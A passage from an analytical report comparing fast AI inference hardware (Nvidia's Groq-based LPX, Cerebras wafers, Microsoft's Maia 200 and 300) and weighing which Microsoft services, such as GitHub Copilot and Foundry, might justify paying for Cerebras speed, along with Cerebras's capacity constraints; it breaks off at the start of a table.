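Nvidia now has its own hardware for fast decode. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a chip company that competed with Cerebras on speed, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. The license is non-exclusive, and Groq continued as a separate company. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion, which suggests Nvidia expected fast inference to become a large market.

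Groq's processor, the LPU, also keeps model weights in SRAM, but Groq cuts its wafers into ordinary chips and links many of them together. Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, plans in advance when each piece of data will move, so the chips spend little time waiting for one another.

In March 2026 Nvidia announced a rack called the Groq 3 LPX, with shipments due in the third quarter. By the companies' own specifications, it has almost as much SRAM as a CS-4 rack but less than a third of the bandwidth:

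| | Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Cerebras CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors in a rack | 256 chips | 3 wafers |
| SRAM | 128 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | About 40 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Where the KV cache stays during decode | On accompanying GPUs | On the wafers |

Either company would need eight racks to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. The bandwidth gap may matter less than it appears, because communication slows the WSE-3 far below the speed its memory would allow and could limit either design.

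The systems differ more in how they divide decode. Cerebras sends the KV cache to the wafers once, and the wafers then generate the whole answer. Nvidia pairs the LPX with Vera Rubin GPUs, and both work on every token. The GPUs keep the cache and handle attention, while the LPUs handle the large blocks of weights that follow attention in each layer.

Nvidia's arrangement suits long contexts because the cache stays in the GPUs' HBM, which has much more room than the LPX's SRAM. But the GPUs and LPUs have to pass data back and forth in every layer. If each transfer took 2 microseconds, a 60-layer model with two transfers per layer would need 240 microseconds per token for transfers. That alone would limit one user to about 4,200 tokens per second, which is still faster than most services need.

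Cerebras has done better in independent measurements so far, running at about 3.5 times the speed of Groq's cloud service in Artificial Analysis's August comparison. But Groq's service is a poor guide to the LPX's performance because it uses an earlier chip and no Nvidia GPUs.

### Why Microsoft might still want Cerebras

It is unclear whether Microsoft has ordered any LPX racks. An order would be unsurprising given how much it buys from Nvidia, and a Cerebras contract would not rule one out. Amazon, which has a partnership with Cerebras and its own SRAM chip, also agreed in March 2026 to buy Groq-based chips from Nvidia, according to Reuters.

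When Microsoft signed in October, Cerebras had been serving large models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to paying customers for months. The LPX was new, and Nvidia designed it to work with Vera Rubin racks, which were only beginning to reach customers. Microsoft could expect to start sooner with Cerebras, especially if it rented systems already running. This advantage will shrink as Nvidia delivers more LPX racks, so it is a better reason for a short first contract than for a long commitment.

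A second supplier could also help Microsoft negotiate. Nvidia can charge high prices partly because customers have few alternatives, and a customer that needs very fast decode might have to rely on Nvidia's hardware if it can't use Cerebras. A modest contract would let Microsoft's engineers learn what Cerebras's wafers can do and would give Microsoft a credible threat to buy more. Microsoft spends about $34 billion a quarter on chips, so a 1% discount on half of that would save about $170 million a quarter. Microsoft hasn't given bargaining power as a reason for the deal, but the savings could cover much of the cost of a small trial.

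Nvidia may not object much to Microsoft's deal with Cerebras, because a joint design it announced with Cerebras in December 2026 lets it sell GPUs for prefill even when Cerebras handles decode. Microsoft signed about two months before that announcement and may not have known the design was coming, but it can now add Cerebras wafers to its Nvidia fleet with support from both suppliers.

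## What Microsoft's own Maia chips do

On 12 October 2026, the month it signed with Cerebras, Microsoft announced Maia 300, the third generation of its own accelerators. Microsoft plans to make Maia the primary inference system for its own products from 2027, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). The Cerebras deal could mean that Maia is falling short, or that Microsoft wants the two kinds of chip for different work.

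### Three generations

Microsoft announced Maia 100 in November 2023. Microsoft's *Azure Maia for the era of AI* describes it as the company's first in-house AI accelerator. The chip used Microsoft's own number formats, which the company replaced with industry-standard ones in the next generation. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* notes that the change makes it easier to move models between Maia and other chips.

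Microsoft's second-generation chip, Maia 200, was late. Wccftech's *Microsoft’s In-House AI Chip Delayed As Firm Worried About Losing To NVIDIA* cites reports by The Information that mass production of the chip, code-named Braga, had slipped from 2025 to 2026 and that design delays had forced Microsoft to rearrange its plans. Microsoft launched Maia 200 on 26 January 2026, with the first machines near Des Moines, Iowa, and told investors in April that the chip was also running in Arizona.

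Microsoft presents the program mainly as a way to cut the cost of AI. *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) introduced the new chip as a step toward making AI "more accessible, affordable, and useful". A day later, *Scaling Azure infrastructure through open collaboration* (D'Sa and Borkar, 2026) described the aim of Azure's infrastructure in almost the same words.

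### How Maia 200 keeps the cost of a token low

Maia 200 is a conventional accelerator compared with Cerebras's wafer. Its 820-square-millimeter die is just under the size limit for an ordinary chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometer process, which fits more than 140 billion transistors on the die. Smaller transistors leave room for more arithmetic circuits and use less energy per operation.

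Most of those circuits work on very short numbers. The chip reaches 10.1 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, half that speed with 8-bit numbers, and an eighth of the 4-bit speed with 16-bit numbers. Short numbers also save memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight instead of 1,000 at eight, so each decode step moves half as much weight data. The low 16-bit speed makes the chip less suitable for training, which often needs the extra precision.

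Dighe and Levin (2026), in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, argue that 4-bit models stay accurate enough for inference, but that won't hold for every model. The compressed versions of gpt-oss-120B that Gao and colleagues tested lost several points on a mathematics test, so Microsoft has to check each model's accuracy before running it with lower-precision numbers.

Each Maia 200 holds model weights and KV cache in 216 gigabytes of HBM, which has a bandwidth of 7 terabytes per second. The four chips in a tray have 864 gigabytes in total. The trillion-weight model would leave 364 gigabytes free, enough for 36 requests with 10 gigabytes of cache each. Cerebras would need 12 wafers just to hold the same weights.

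Serving all 36 requests at once would be cheap but slow. Different requests use different experts, so in the worst case each decode step reads nearly the whole memory, which takes about 31 milliseconds. Each user would then get about 33 tokens per second, and the tray would produce almost 1,200. These figures count only the time spent reading memory.

Maia 200 also has 272 megabytes of SRAM, far too little to hold a large model. Programmers use it as a work area and control in software what stays there. During attention, for example, the chip can keep partial results in SRAM instead of writing them to HBM and reading them back, which saves time and energy. The WSE-3 has about 160 times as much SRAM because it has to hold the model there.

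Maia's network is cheap for its speed. Direct links join the four accelerators in a tray, which helps when a model layer is split across them. Beyond the tray, Ethernet switches connect up to 6,144 accelerators. Microsoft can buy these switches from several suppliers, and it doesn't need separate network cards because each Maia has a network controller on the die. Each accelerator can send 1.4 terabytes per second, about nine times the external bandwidth of a whole WSE-3.

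At 750 watts, a Maia 200 is also fairly easy to install. Dighe and Levin write that it fits the same racks and power systems as Azure's GPUs and works in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled data centers. Microsoft can therefore put it in older buildings, which helps because the company has been short of space with power. The CS-3, by contrast, needs a large flow of cool liquid.

### What the 30% claim compares

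Microsoft's post *Maia 200* puts the chip's performance per dollar at 30% above "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today". If that is right, each token costs about 23% less. The post doesn't name the other hardware, but it was likely Nvidia's GB300, the newest Nvidia system in Azure at the time. It also doesn't specify the model or the speed per user. Both matter. For example, the cheapest chip at 30 tokens per second per user may not be the cheapest at 300.

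The 30% may come partly from what Microsoft pays for chips. The price of an Nvidia GPU includes Nvidia's profit, while Microsoft pays for Maia's manufacturing and its own design work. Maia could therefore do less work per chip than a GPU and still be better value. The design cost per chip also falls as Microsoft makes more of them. If designing one generation cost $1 billion, for example, that would add $10,000 to each chip in a run of 100,000 and $1,000 in a run of a million. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to use Maia widely once it has paid for the design.

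Microsoft published some measurements of Maia 200 at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the chip came very close to its theoretical limit on matrix multiplication and reached 1.65 petaflops on attention. When chips combined their results in one test, the network carried almost 1.3 terabytes per second. These figures suggest that the hardware works as designed, but they measure individual operations, so they don't show how quickly or cheaply the chip can process a user's request.

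Outsiders have had little chance to test that. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported that it was unclear at launch when Azure customers would be able to use Maia servers. A testing firm can time Copilot's answers, but it can't tell which chip produced them. The evidence for Cerebras's speed is better because Artificial Analysis has measured it through a public service.

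### What Maia 300 adds

Maia 300 improves memory bandwidth more than anything else. Each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, a newer type of memory, with a bandwidth of 18 terabytes per second, about 2.5 times that of Maia 200. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports that peak arithmetic speed rises by at most 36%. The new chip should therefore speed up decode more than prefill.

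Microsoft will also be able to use software to assign some Maia chips to prefill and others to decode, and to move the KV cache between them over the same Ethernet network. This is the same division of work that Cerebras offers with AMD and Nvidia, except that Maia chips do both jobs. If the mix of traffic changes, Microsoft can reassign chips instead of leaving some idle.

Microsoft claims that a full rack of 96 accelerators will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. The new rack has twice as many accelerators and five times the total memory bandwidth. The rest of the gain could come partly from new storage formats that use fewer than three bits per number, which would reduce the data read for each token, and partly from the larger memory, which allows larger batches.

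At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, Kishan (2026) repeated the sevenfold figure and an expected 40% gain in tokens per watt over "leading GPU-based systems". Microsoft hasn't deployed the chip in production, so the 40% is a forecast. Its significance also depends on whether the comparison is with Nvidia's Blackwell chips or the Vera Rubin systems that Maia 300 will compete with in 2027. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned the claim.

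### Where Maia runs, and how many there are

When Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January, it planned to run several models on the chip, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It said the chip would benefit Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and Foundry, which businesses use to build applications on AI models. Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which develops the company's own models, would use the chip to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. For much of that work, nobody is waiting for each answer, so low cost matters more than speed.

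By July, Maia 200 was running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own MAI models. Microsoft reported 40% better performance per watt for the MAI models, which it designs together with the chip, but gave no baseline. In October, Peddie listed Copilot as running on Maia 200, with GitHub Copilot and Foundry due to follow by the end of the year. Foundry was therefore not yet running on the chip about nine months after Microsoft had named it at the launch.

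Microsoft has not disclosed how many Maia 200s it has installed or what share of its AI work they do. Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Microsoft was in talks with TSMC about 2027 capacity for more than 300,000 next-generation chips. The headline of The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026) describes these talks as an order. The same article reports a longer-term ambition of more than a million chips, and says TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to HBM, is tight through 2027.

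A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator. At that rate, 300,000 accelerators would use about 520 megawatts. Microsoft has been adding roughly a gigawatt of capacity each quarter, so that is only about an eighth of what it adds in a year. Two gigawatts of Maia would take about 1.15 million accelerators, so the "multi-gigawatt" plan will probably continue past 2027, and Microsoft will keep buying GPUs in the meantime.

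Even so, the Maia program will be much larger than any likely Cerebras contract. At the rate OpenAI pays, $1 billion would buy Cerebras computing capacity that uses only about a fourteenth as much power as 300,000 Maia chips would.

### Maia and the wafer compared

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that holds the model | HBM3e | HBM4 | SRAM |
| Capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 44 GB |
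| Bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | About 21,000 TB/s |
| Time to read all of it once | 31 ms | 16 ms | 0.002 ms |
| Strongest use | Serving many users at low cost | The same, with faster answers | Very fast answers for each user |
| Supplier | Microsoft designs it and TSMC makes it | Microsoft designs it and TSMC makes it | Cerebras |
| Owner of the machines | Microsoft | Microsoft | Undisclosed, probably Cerebras |

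One Cerebras wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, as much as 33 Maia 200 chips. Together, those chips have about 160 times the wafer's memory, so they can hold many more users' caches. The wafer has about 90 times their memory bandwidth, so it can read what it holds far more quickly.

Maia could still be fast. If four Maia 200s served a single user with the trillion-weight model, reading its 35 billion active weights at four bits each would take 625 microseconds per token. If the chips exchanged results twice in each of 60 layers, at 2 microseconds per exchange, that would add 240 microseconds. They could then generate at most about 1,150 tokens per second, slightly above the 981 that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras. Four Maia 300s could reach about 2,000.

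Real services would run well below those ceilings. The fastest GPU cloud ran Kimi at no more than about a sixth of the ceiling that a similar calculation gives for eight GPUs. A tray that served one person would also waste most of its capacity, whereas a Cerebras operator can give idle wafers to other users. Microsoft might therefore match Cerebras's speed with Maia in a demonstration but be unable to sell that speed at a reasonable price.

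### The case that Maia is falling short

Microsoft started designing AI chips years after Amazon and Google, and Maia is widely seen as less mature than their chips, according to Business Standard. Anthropic alone has deals to use a million of Amazon's and Google's accelerators, while Microsoft named no outside customers when it announced Maia 300. Maia 200 arrived late and reached Foundry more slowly than Microsoft suggested at launch. Maia 300 won't enter production until 2027, so in October 2026 Microsoft couldn't count on having many of the chips when the Cerebras service was due to start.

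This evidence shows that Maia is behind schedule, but the Cerebras contract adds little to that evidence. If Microsoft needed to replace missing Maia chips, GPUs would be the obvious choice, so its large purchases from Nvidia and AMD are a better sign than the contract that Maia can't yet supply enough ordinary inference. Microsoft was also expanding Maia when it signed with Cerebras, which suggests it didn't consider the design a failure.

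A narrower, more convincing argument is that Maia may be good at cheap inference but unable to provide very fast answers at an acceptable cost. Microsoft's plans give this some support. According to Peddie, the company is aiming Maia 300 at long-context reasoning, chats that need quick replies, and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Two of these three uses overlap with what Cerebras sells, so Microsoft evidently wants Maia to be faster. Cerebras could supply that speed until Maia 300 is widely available. Microsoft might then let a short contract end once its own chip is fast enough.

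### The case that the chips do different work

Dighe and Levin wrote in January that different uses of AI need different balances of speed and cost, so Azure needs "a portfolio approach". Their examples were interactive assistants, which need quick responses, and large batches of summaries, which need high throughput at low cost. Cerebras's wafers would fit easily into such a portfolio, but the passage doesn't establish that Microsoft meant to buy a faster chip from someone else. Dighe and Levin were introducing Maia, which Microsoft uses for Copilot as well as for background work.

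Amazon's choices are better evidence. Its Trainium chips are more widely used than Maia, yet it still signed with Cerebras and developed its own SRAM decode chip. Amazon apparently concluded that an accelerator built around HBM, even a successful one, was not enough for the fastest services. Microsoft could reach the same conclusion even if it is satisfied with Maia.

Maia 300's extra bandwidth will narrow the gap with Cerebras, but each Cerebras wafer will still have more than a thousand times the bandwidth of one Maia accelerator. Each Maia will have more than six times the memory of a wafer. It therefore makes sense for Microsoft to send most requests to Maia, the cheaper chip, and pay more for Cerebras only where customers will notice the speed.

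Microsoft therefore more likely signed with Cerebras for different work from Maia's, although the narrower criticism of Maia could also be right. Microsoft may be satisfied with Maia for most inference and still need Cerebras for a small part that must run fast. How long it needs Cerebras depends on how Maia 300 performs with real users in 2027.

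## Which Microsoft services could use faster answers

Paying more for Cerebras makes sense only if Microsoft has a service whose users will notice the speed. Neither company has named one, and Microsoft's announcements from October and November 2026 about Foundry, GitHub, its own models and the Ignite conference apparently don't connect any service with Cerebras. On 17 November, five days after Cerebras disclosed the deal, Microsoft (2026) began selling OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models in Foundry in three forms, none of which is a fast mode. One has the broadest capacity, one keeps data within a chosen region, and one reserves capacity so that response times are predictable.

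This is only weak evidence against a fast service. Microsoft had little reason to advertise such a service months before it could launch, and Feldman has put off giving details until 2027.

### When speed matters to a user

People read English at roughly five tokens per second, so a chatbot that writes 50 tokens per second is already much faster than its reader. More speed helps when the user is waiting for the end of the output. A reasoning model may write 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer begins, which takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second and five seconds at 1,000.

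Agents gain more because they call a model many times, and each call depends on the result of the one before. Suppose an agent makes 40 successive calls of 500 tokens each to fix a bug. Generating those 20,000 tokens takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 20 seconds at 1,000. But the agent also searches files, runs tests or waits for a website between calls, and faster decoding doesn't shorten those steps.

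| Tool time after each call | Total at 100 tokens/s | Total at 1,000 tokens/s | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 s | 20 s | 10 times |
| 1 second | 240 s | 60 s | 4 times |
| 3 seconds | 320 s | 140 s | 2.3 times |
| 10 seconds | 600 s | 420 s | 1.4 times |

Network delays and the pause for prefill have the same effect as tool time. The returns from faster generation also diminish quickly. With three seconds of tool time per call, a service running at 400 tokens per second would finish in 170 seconds, achieving five-sixths of the saving that 1,000 tokens per second would bring. Microsoft may therefore not need a wafer's full speed for many agents, and a well-tuned GPU or Maia service could be fast enough.

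Faster answers also matter more when someone is waiting for them. A programmer who checks every change before asking for the next will care more about an extra two minutes per task than one who starts several agents before lunch.

### OpenAI's fast modes

The best evidence of what customers do with the speed comes from OpenAI, which contracted for Cerebras capacity to get faster responses. OpenAI started in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes it as a smaller coding model and the first GPT model OpenAI ran on non-Nvidia hardware. According to Sacra's *Cerebras*, OpenAI released it as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers. They got the speed partly by accepting a smaller model.

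On 13 August, OpenAI offered similar speed on GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of its Standard service, which implies about 54 tokens per second for Standard. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says the faster mode doesn't reduce quality.

OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast when a system fails. During the outage, the model reads logs, compares them with recent code changes and suggests the next check. OpenAI's researchers used to launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, but they now expect to fit several rounds into a working day. The trading firm Jane Street, an early customer, told OpenAI that the speed lets developers work alongside the model with more focus.

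Only selected customers could use the preview. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* asks applicants to describe their workload, expected usage and problems with delay, and OpenAI selects them based on fit and available capacity. ServerNews, citing Cerebras, reports that GPT-5.6's Ultrafast mode exceeded all expectations but that Cerebras didn't have enough capacity for a full launch. A preview for selected customers can't show how many others would pay.

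OpenAI then offered a fast mode, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs instead of Cerebras hardware. Harris (2026) of Nvidia reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it runs at up to eight times the speed of Astra's Standard mode. It became available on 1 October to all API developers and to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users, many more people than the August preview reached. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs inference on the GPUs.

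Cerebras's shortage may explain the choice of hardware, since ServerNews reports that Astra could also run on the wafers. Astra still weakens the argument that Microsoft needs Cerebras to sell fast OpenAI models, because Microsoft has a very large number of Blackwell GPUs and could use them the same way if it had equally good software.

### What speed costs

OpenAI sells the same model at different speeds, so its prices show roughly how much it thinks customers value speed. The figures below are for GPT-6.2 Astra and come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, as of late November 2026.

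| How the customer buys it | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Batch, for work that can wait | $20 |
| Background, finished within 8 hours | $24 |
| Background, finished within 2 hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 |

From March, customers who choose the fastest option will pay twelve times as much for the same output as those who choose the slowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode gave up to 2.5 times the Standard speed at twice the price, according to a forum post titled *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*. At its normal price, Ultrafast costs six times as much and runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times as fast, so the price per unit of speed is about the same. Both modes charge the higher rate for input as well as output.

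The input rate matters a lot for agents because they resend their whole context with each call. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has 50,000 tokens of cached context and uses GPT-6 Astra, and that the model writes 100 tokens per second in Standard mode. Counting only output and cached input, the task costs $3 in Standard mode and $18 in Ultrafast. Ultrafast saves 175 seconds of writing, so the customer pays about $310 extra for each hour saved.

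That is too much for most programming, though it may be worth paying during an outage that costs a company thousands of dollars a minute. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, the same task costs $0.40, or $2.40 with Ultrafast. If Ultrafast speeds Sol up as much, an hour saved costs about $41, less than many companies pay for an hour of an engineer's time. Speed is therefore easier to sell on a mid-priced model than on the most expensive one.

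These prices are only a rough guide to what Microsoft could charge for Cerebras computing. OpenAI announced the August preview without a price, GPT-6 Astra's fast mode runs on GPUs, and it is unclear which chips run the others. The half-price offer on GPT-6.2 Ultrafast is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI may be trying to win customers for a new product or may have found that few would pay six times the Standard rate.

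### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, probably has the clearest need for speed, at least in its agent mode. An agent that edits several files and runs the tests may write tens of thousands of tokens while the programmer waits. When Copilot only suggests the rest of a line, it writes perhaps 20 tokens, and most of the wait comes from the network and from processing the prompt.

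Competitors already use Cerebras for this work. Sacra reports that Cognition's coding model, SWE-1.5, runs on Cerebras at up to 950 tokens per second, about 13 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cline, a coding assistant with more than 1.8 million installations in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, also has a partnership with Cerebras. Competition from these products and Codex-Spark gives Microsoft a reason to make Copilot faster.

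Copilot and Cerebras also had a direct link before the October agreement. By October 2025, Cerebras was advertising a VS Code extension for GitHub Copilot on Microsoft Marketplace, with speeds of 2,000 tokens per second and prices from $10. Customers paid Cerebras for the computing. The extension shows that the two products can work together and that Cerebras saw Copilot's users as likely customers, but not that Microsoft planned to pay for the service itself.

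Copilot's requests are less suited to Cerebras's wafers because the caches for long coding contexts take up scarce SRAM, even if other chips handle prefill. Microsoft could keep costs down by sending Cerebras only the interactive sessions and running background agents on Maia or GPUs.

### Models sold through Foundry

Foundry's customers build their own applications, and some need fast answers for the uses OpenAI listed for Ultrafast, such as checking transactions for fraud or answering shoppers before they leave. Microsoft wouldn't have to guess which customers these are, because it could add a fast option at a higher price and let customers choose it.

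Microsoft sells GPT-6.2 Astra in Foundry at OpenAI's Standard price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But OpenAI also sells Fast and Ultrafast modes, which Foundry didn't offer at launch. Customers who want the highest speed therefore have a reason to buy from OpenAI instead of Azure. Cerebras could help Microsoft offer similar speeds, although Astra's Fast mode shows that GPUs might do so too.

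The largest OpenAI models would be expensive to host. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but if GPT-6.2 Astra had 5 trillion weights at one byte each, Microsoft would need 114 wafers to hold one copy, not counting the KV cache. Sol is probably the better candidate because it is cheaper to use and may be smaller, and Cerebras has already run an earlier version of it.

Open-weight models would be even simpler to offer. Cerebras already serves gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K2.6, so Microsoft could offer the Cerebras versions in Foundry without adapting a model or asking a competitor for permission. Artificial Analysis found Azure's gpt-oss-120B service much slower than Cerebras's. However, customers can already buy the Cerebras versions directly from Cerebras.

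### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement that lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and kept OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure. Microsoft has since lost at least part of that exclusivity, because OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud as well as its own API (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Microsoft still receives OpenAI's newest models but now has to compete with Amazon to sell them.

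Ultrafast is a way of running a model, so a license to use the model could well cover a fast version. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models on Maia, which suggests it can adapt them to hardware OpenAI doesn't use. Codex-Spark is a separate model, but the agreement covers OpenAI's models in general and might include it.

The software is less certain. Cerebras could presumably reuse its own work adapting Sol to the wafers, but OpenAI might not have to share its part. OpenAI might also object to Microsoft placing Sol's weights in a Cerebras data center. A security objection would be fairly weak, since OpenAI has accepted that risk for its own service. But it has a commercial reason to object, because Microsoft would be using scarce Cerebras capacity to sell a rival to Ultrafast.

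The full terms aren't public, so Microsoft may need OpenAI's consent. If Microsoft has the rights, it could benefit from work that OpenAI pays for. Sacra reports that OpenAI and Cerebras are designing future models and hardware together, and a model designed to fit the wafers would be cheaper for Microsoft to run on them too.

### Microsoft's own models and voice

Microsoft can run its own MAI models on Cerebras without anyone's permission. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) introduced a lightweight coding model built into GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Microsoft has not disclosed the model's size, but if it had 100 billion weights at one byte each, it would fit on three wafers, compared with 23 for a trillion-weight model. Microsoft could then put copies in several regions fairly cheaply.

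A small model gains less from moving to Cerebras because GPUs and Maia chips already run it quickly. Microsoft's reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, could benefit more because it writes out long reasoning before it answers.

Microsoft could offer a few of its MAI models on Cerebras hardware, though it has not announced a plan to do so. It designs these models together with its own Maia chip, so Maia is the obvious chip to run them on. But Amazon also designs its own models and chips, and Sacra reports that Amazon planned to offer its Nova models on Cerebras hardware.

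Voice services need quick replies, but most of their work doesn't need Cerebras's wafer-scale chips. People speak at three or four tokens per second, so almost any accelerator can produce words fast enough. Microsoft's MAI-Voice-2.1 already generates speech with little delay, and speech models tend to be small. The problem is the silence before the reply, when a language model may have to look up an order, check a policy and decide what to offer. If that takes three model calls of 200 tokens each, the caller waits about 11 seconds at GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard speed and less than one second at 750 tokens per second, plus the time for the lookups.

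Microsoft sells software for customer service centers, where such a delay could matter a great deal. It could run the language model on Cerebras chips and leave speech recognition and speech generation on other chips. OpenAI lists voice and support among the intended uses of Ultrafast, which supports the idea, but there is no direct evidence that Microsoft plans to do this.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

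Microsoft 365 Copilot has many users but less need for speed, because much of its work is writing summaries and drafts that people read as they appear. Users would notice faster answers when Copilot builds a long spreadsheet or searches a company's files. Notion, which makes workplace software, uses Cerebras to return search results in under 300 milliseconds, according to Sacra. Microsoft could do the same with a small model and short answers, which suit Cerebras's wafers.

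Cost is a serious obstacle for the rest of the product. Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot at $30 per user per month, a fixed fee that doesn't rise when the computing becomes more expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, 500,000 output tokens per user per month from GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $5 in Standard mode and $30 in Ultrafast at the full rate, which equals the entire launch price. Microsoft's own costs are presumably lower, but it would still need to limit fast answers to a few tasks or a more expensive subscription. It already runs Copilot on Maia 200, a chip it designed to generate tokens cheaply.

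### Customers who would rather pay less

Many customers want lower bills more than faster answers. OpenAI cut prices in July 2026, lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest version, by about 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) observed that customers had recently seemed much more interested in price and that cheap Chinese open-weight models were adding to the pressure.

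Microsoft has responded to the same demand with its recent products. The Information's *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers’ AI Costs* reported before Ignite that the company would introduce a system in Azure to lower customers' costs of running AI. Microsoft AI advertised its October coding model as better, faster and a quarter of the cost. When Microsoft began selling GPT-6.2 in Foundry, it told customers to look at the cost of a whole task and emphasized that Astra needs fewer output tokens than its predecessor. Using fewer tokens also makes answers arrive sooner without new hardware.

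One way to save money in Foundry is to cache a prompt for 12 hours instead of 30 minutes. For GPT-6.2 Astra, storing a million tokens for 12 hours costs $20, and each later use costs $0.40. Storing them for 30 minutes costs $10, but the customer has to pay again if the agent returns after they expire. For an agent that runs three times in a day, hours apart, the 12-hour cache costs $20.80 and the 30-minute cache costs $30. The longer cache also avoids repeating prefill, so the agent starts sooner each time it returns.

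This doesn't rule out a fast service, because some customers may want speed while others want low prices. In July, for example, OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra but kept Sol's price and made Sol faster, according to Axios and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Microsoft could likewise sell cheap tokens to most customers and fast ones to a minority.

That makes a paid option in Foundry the most likely first use of Cerebras, followed by interactive agents in GitHub Copilot. In both cases, Microsoft could charge extra for the speed and add capacity as customers bought it. Making Copilot faster by default for everyone would require far more hardware, and most users would gain little.

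## Whether Cerebras can supply the capacity

A fast option in Foundry or GitHub Copilot would need installed Cerebras systems, and Cerebras is already late delivering some of OpenAI's capacity. TSMC has to make each wafer, Cerebras and its contractors have to build a computer around it, and someone has to install the computer in a data center with enough power and cooling. Data centers currently limit capacity the most.

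### From wafer to finished machine

TSMC makes the wafers on a 5-nanometer process, which is older than the 3-nanometer process it uses for Maia 200. According to Zhitong Finance's transcript of the August earnings call, Feldman said Cerebras had the wafers it needed, partly because 5-nanometer production costs less and is easier to get. Cerebras also does not use HBM or CoWoS, the TSMC packaging method that joins processors to HBM.

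The capacity would take fairly few wafers. At 25 kilowatts each, at most 28,000 CS-3s could run on 700 megawatts. CS-4 wafers apparently draw about twice as much power, so the same supply could run about 13,000 of them.

The memory shortage affects Cerebras even though its chips don't use HBM. Each CS-3 works with a large server of ordinary memory, and Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the parts cost from $350,000 to $450,000 after memory prices rose. Moving prefill to GPUs also makes Cerebras's own cloud depend on chips that use HBM.

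The power modules are another possible weak point. Vicor, an American maker of power components, designed them for the wafer. Xie and colleagues estimate that Cerebras spends nearly as much on Vicor's parts for each system as on TSMC's wafer. Custom parts are hard to replace quickly, so a problem at Vicor could leave Cerebras with wafers it can't use, although there is no sign of such a problem.

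In May 2026 Cerebras still assembled its own systems. By August it was working with two contract manufacturers, Flex and Sanmina, and could build machines four times as fast as in the first half of 2025. It expected manufacturing capacity to grow more than tenfold during 2026 and another three to four times in 2027. In November Cerebras still expected to reach tenfold growth by the end of the year, and Feldman blamed the cost of the expansion for low hardware margins, ServerNews reports.

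Revenue isn't enough to confirm the increase, because Cerebras keeps many of the machines for its own cloud. Core hardware revenue rose only from $82.1 million in the second quarter to $86 million in the third. But the company's fourth-quarter forecast implies that hardware revenue will roughly double, so Cerebras evidently expects to have machines to sell.

### Finding buildings with power

By November, Cerebras had planned about 700 megawatts of capacity, most of it under contract and due to open by mid-2027. Little of this is running yet. OpenAI's contract is worth about $27 million per megawatt, or $7 million to $9 million a year if each megawatt is used for three to four years. At that rate, Cerebras's third-quarter cloud revenue of $145 million would come from roughly 65 to 85 megawatts. The estimate is rough because other customers may pay different prices, but it suggests that Cerebras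 has to increase its working capacity eight- to elevenfold to reach the planned total.

New capacity will start to arrive in December 2026 at the earliest, which is why Cerebras expects flat cloud revenue in the fourth quarter. The first revenue from Microsoft is due in the following quarter, so any capacity that Cerebras hosts for Microsoft would probably have to come from the first few sites to open.

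| Location | What Cerebras has planned |
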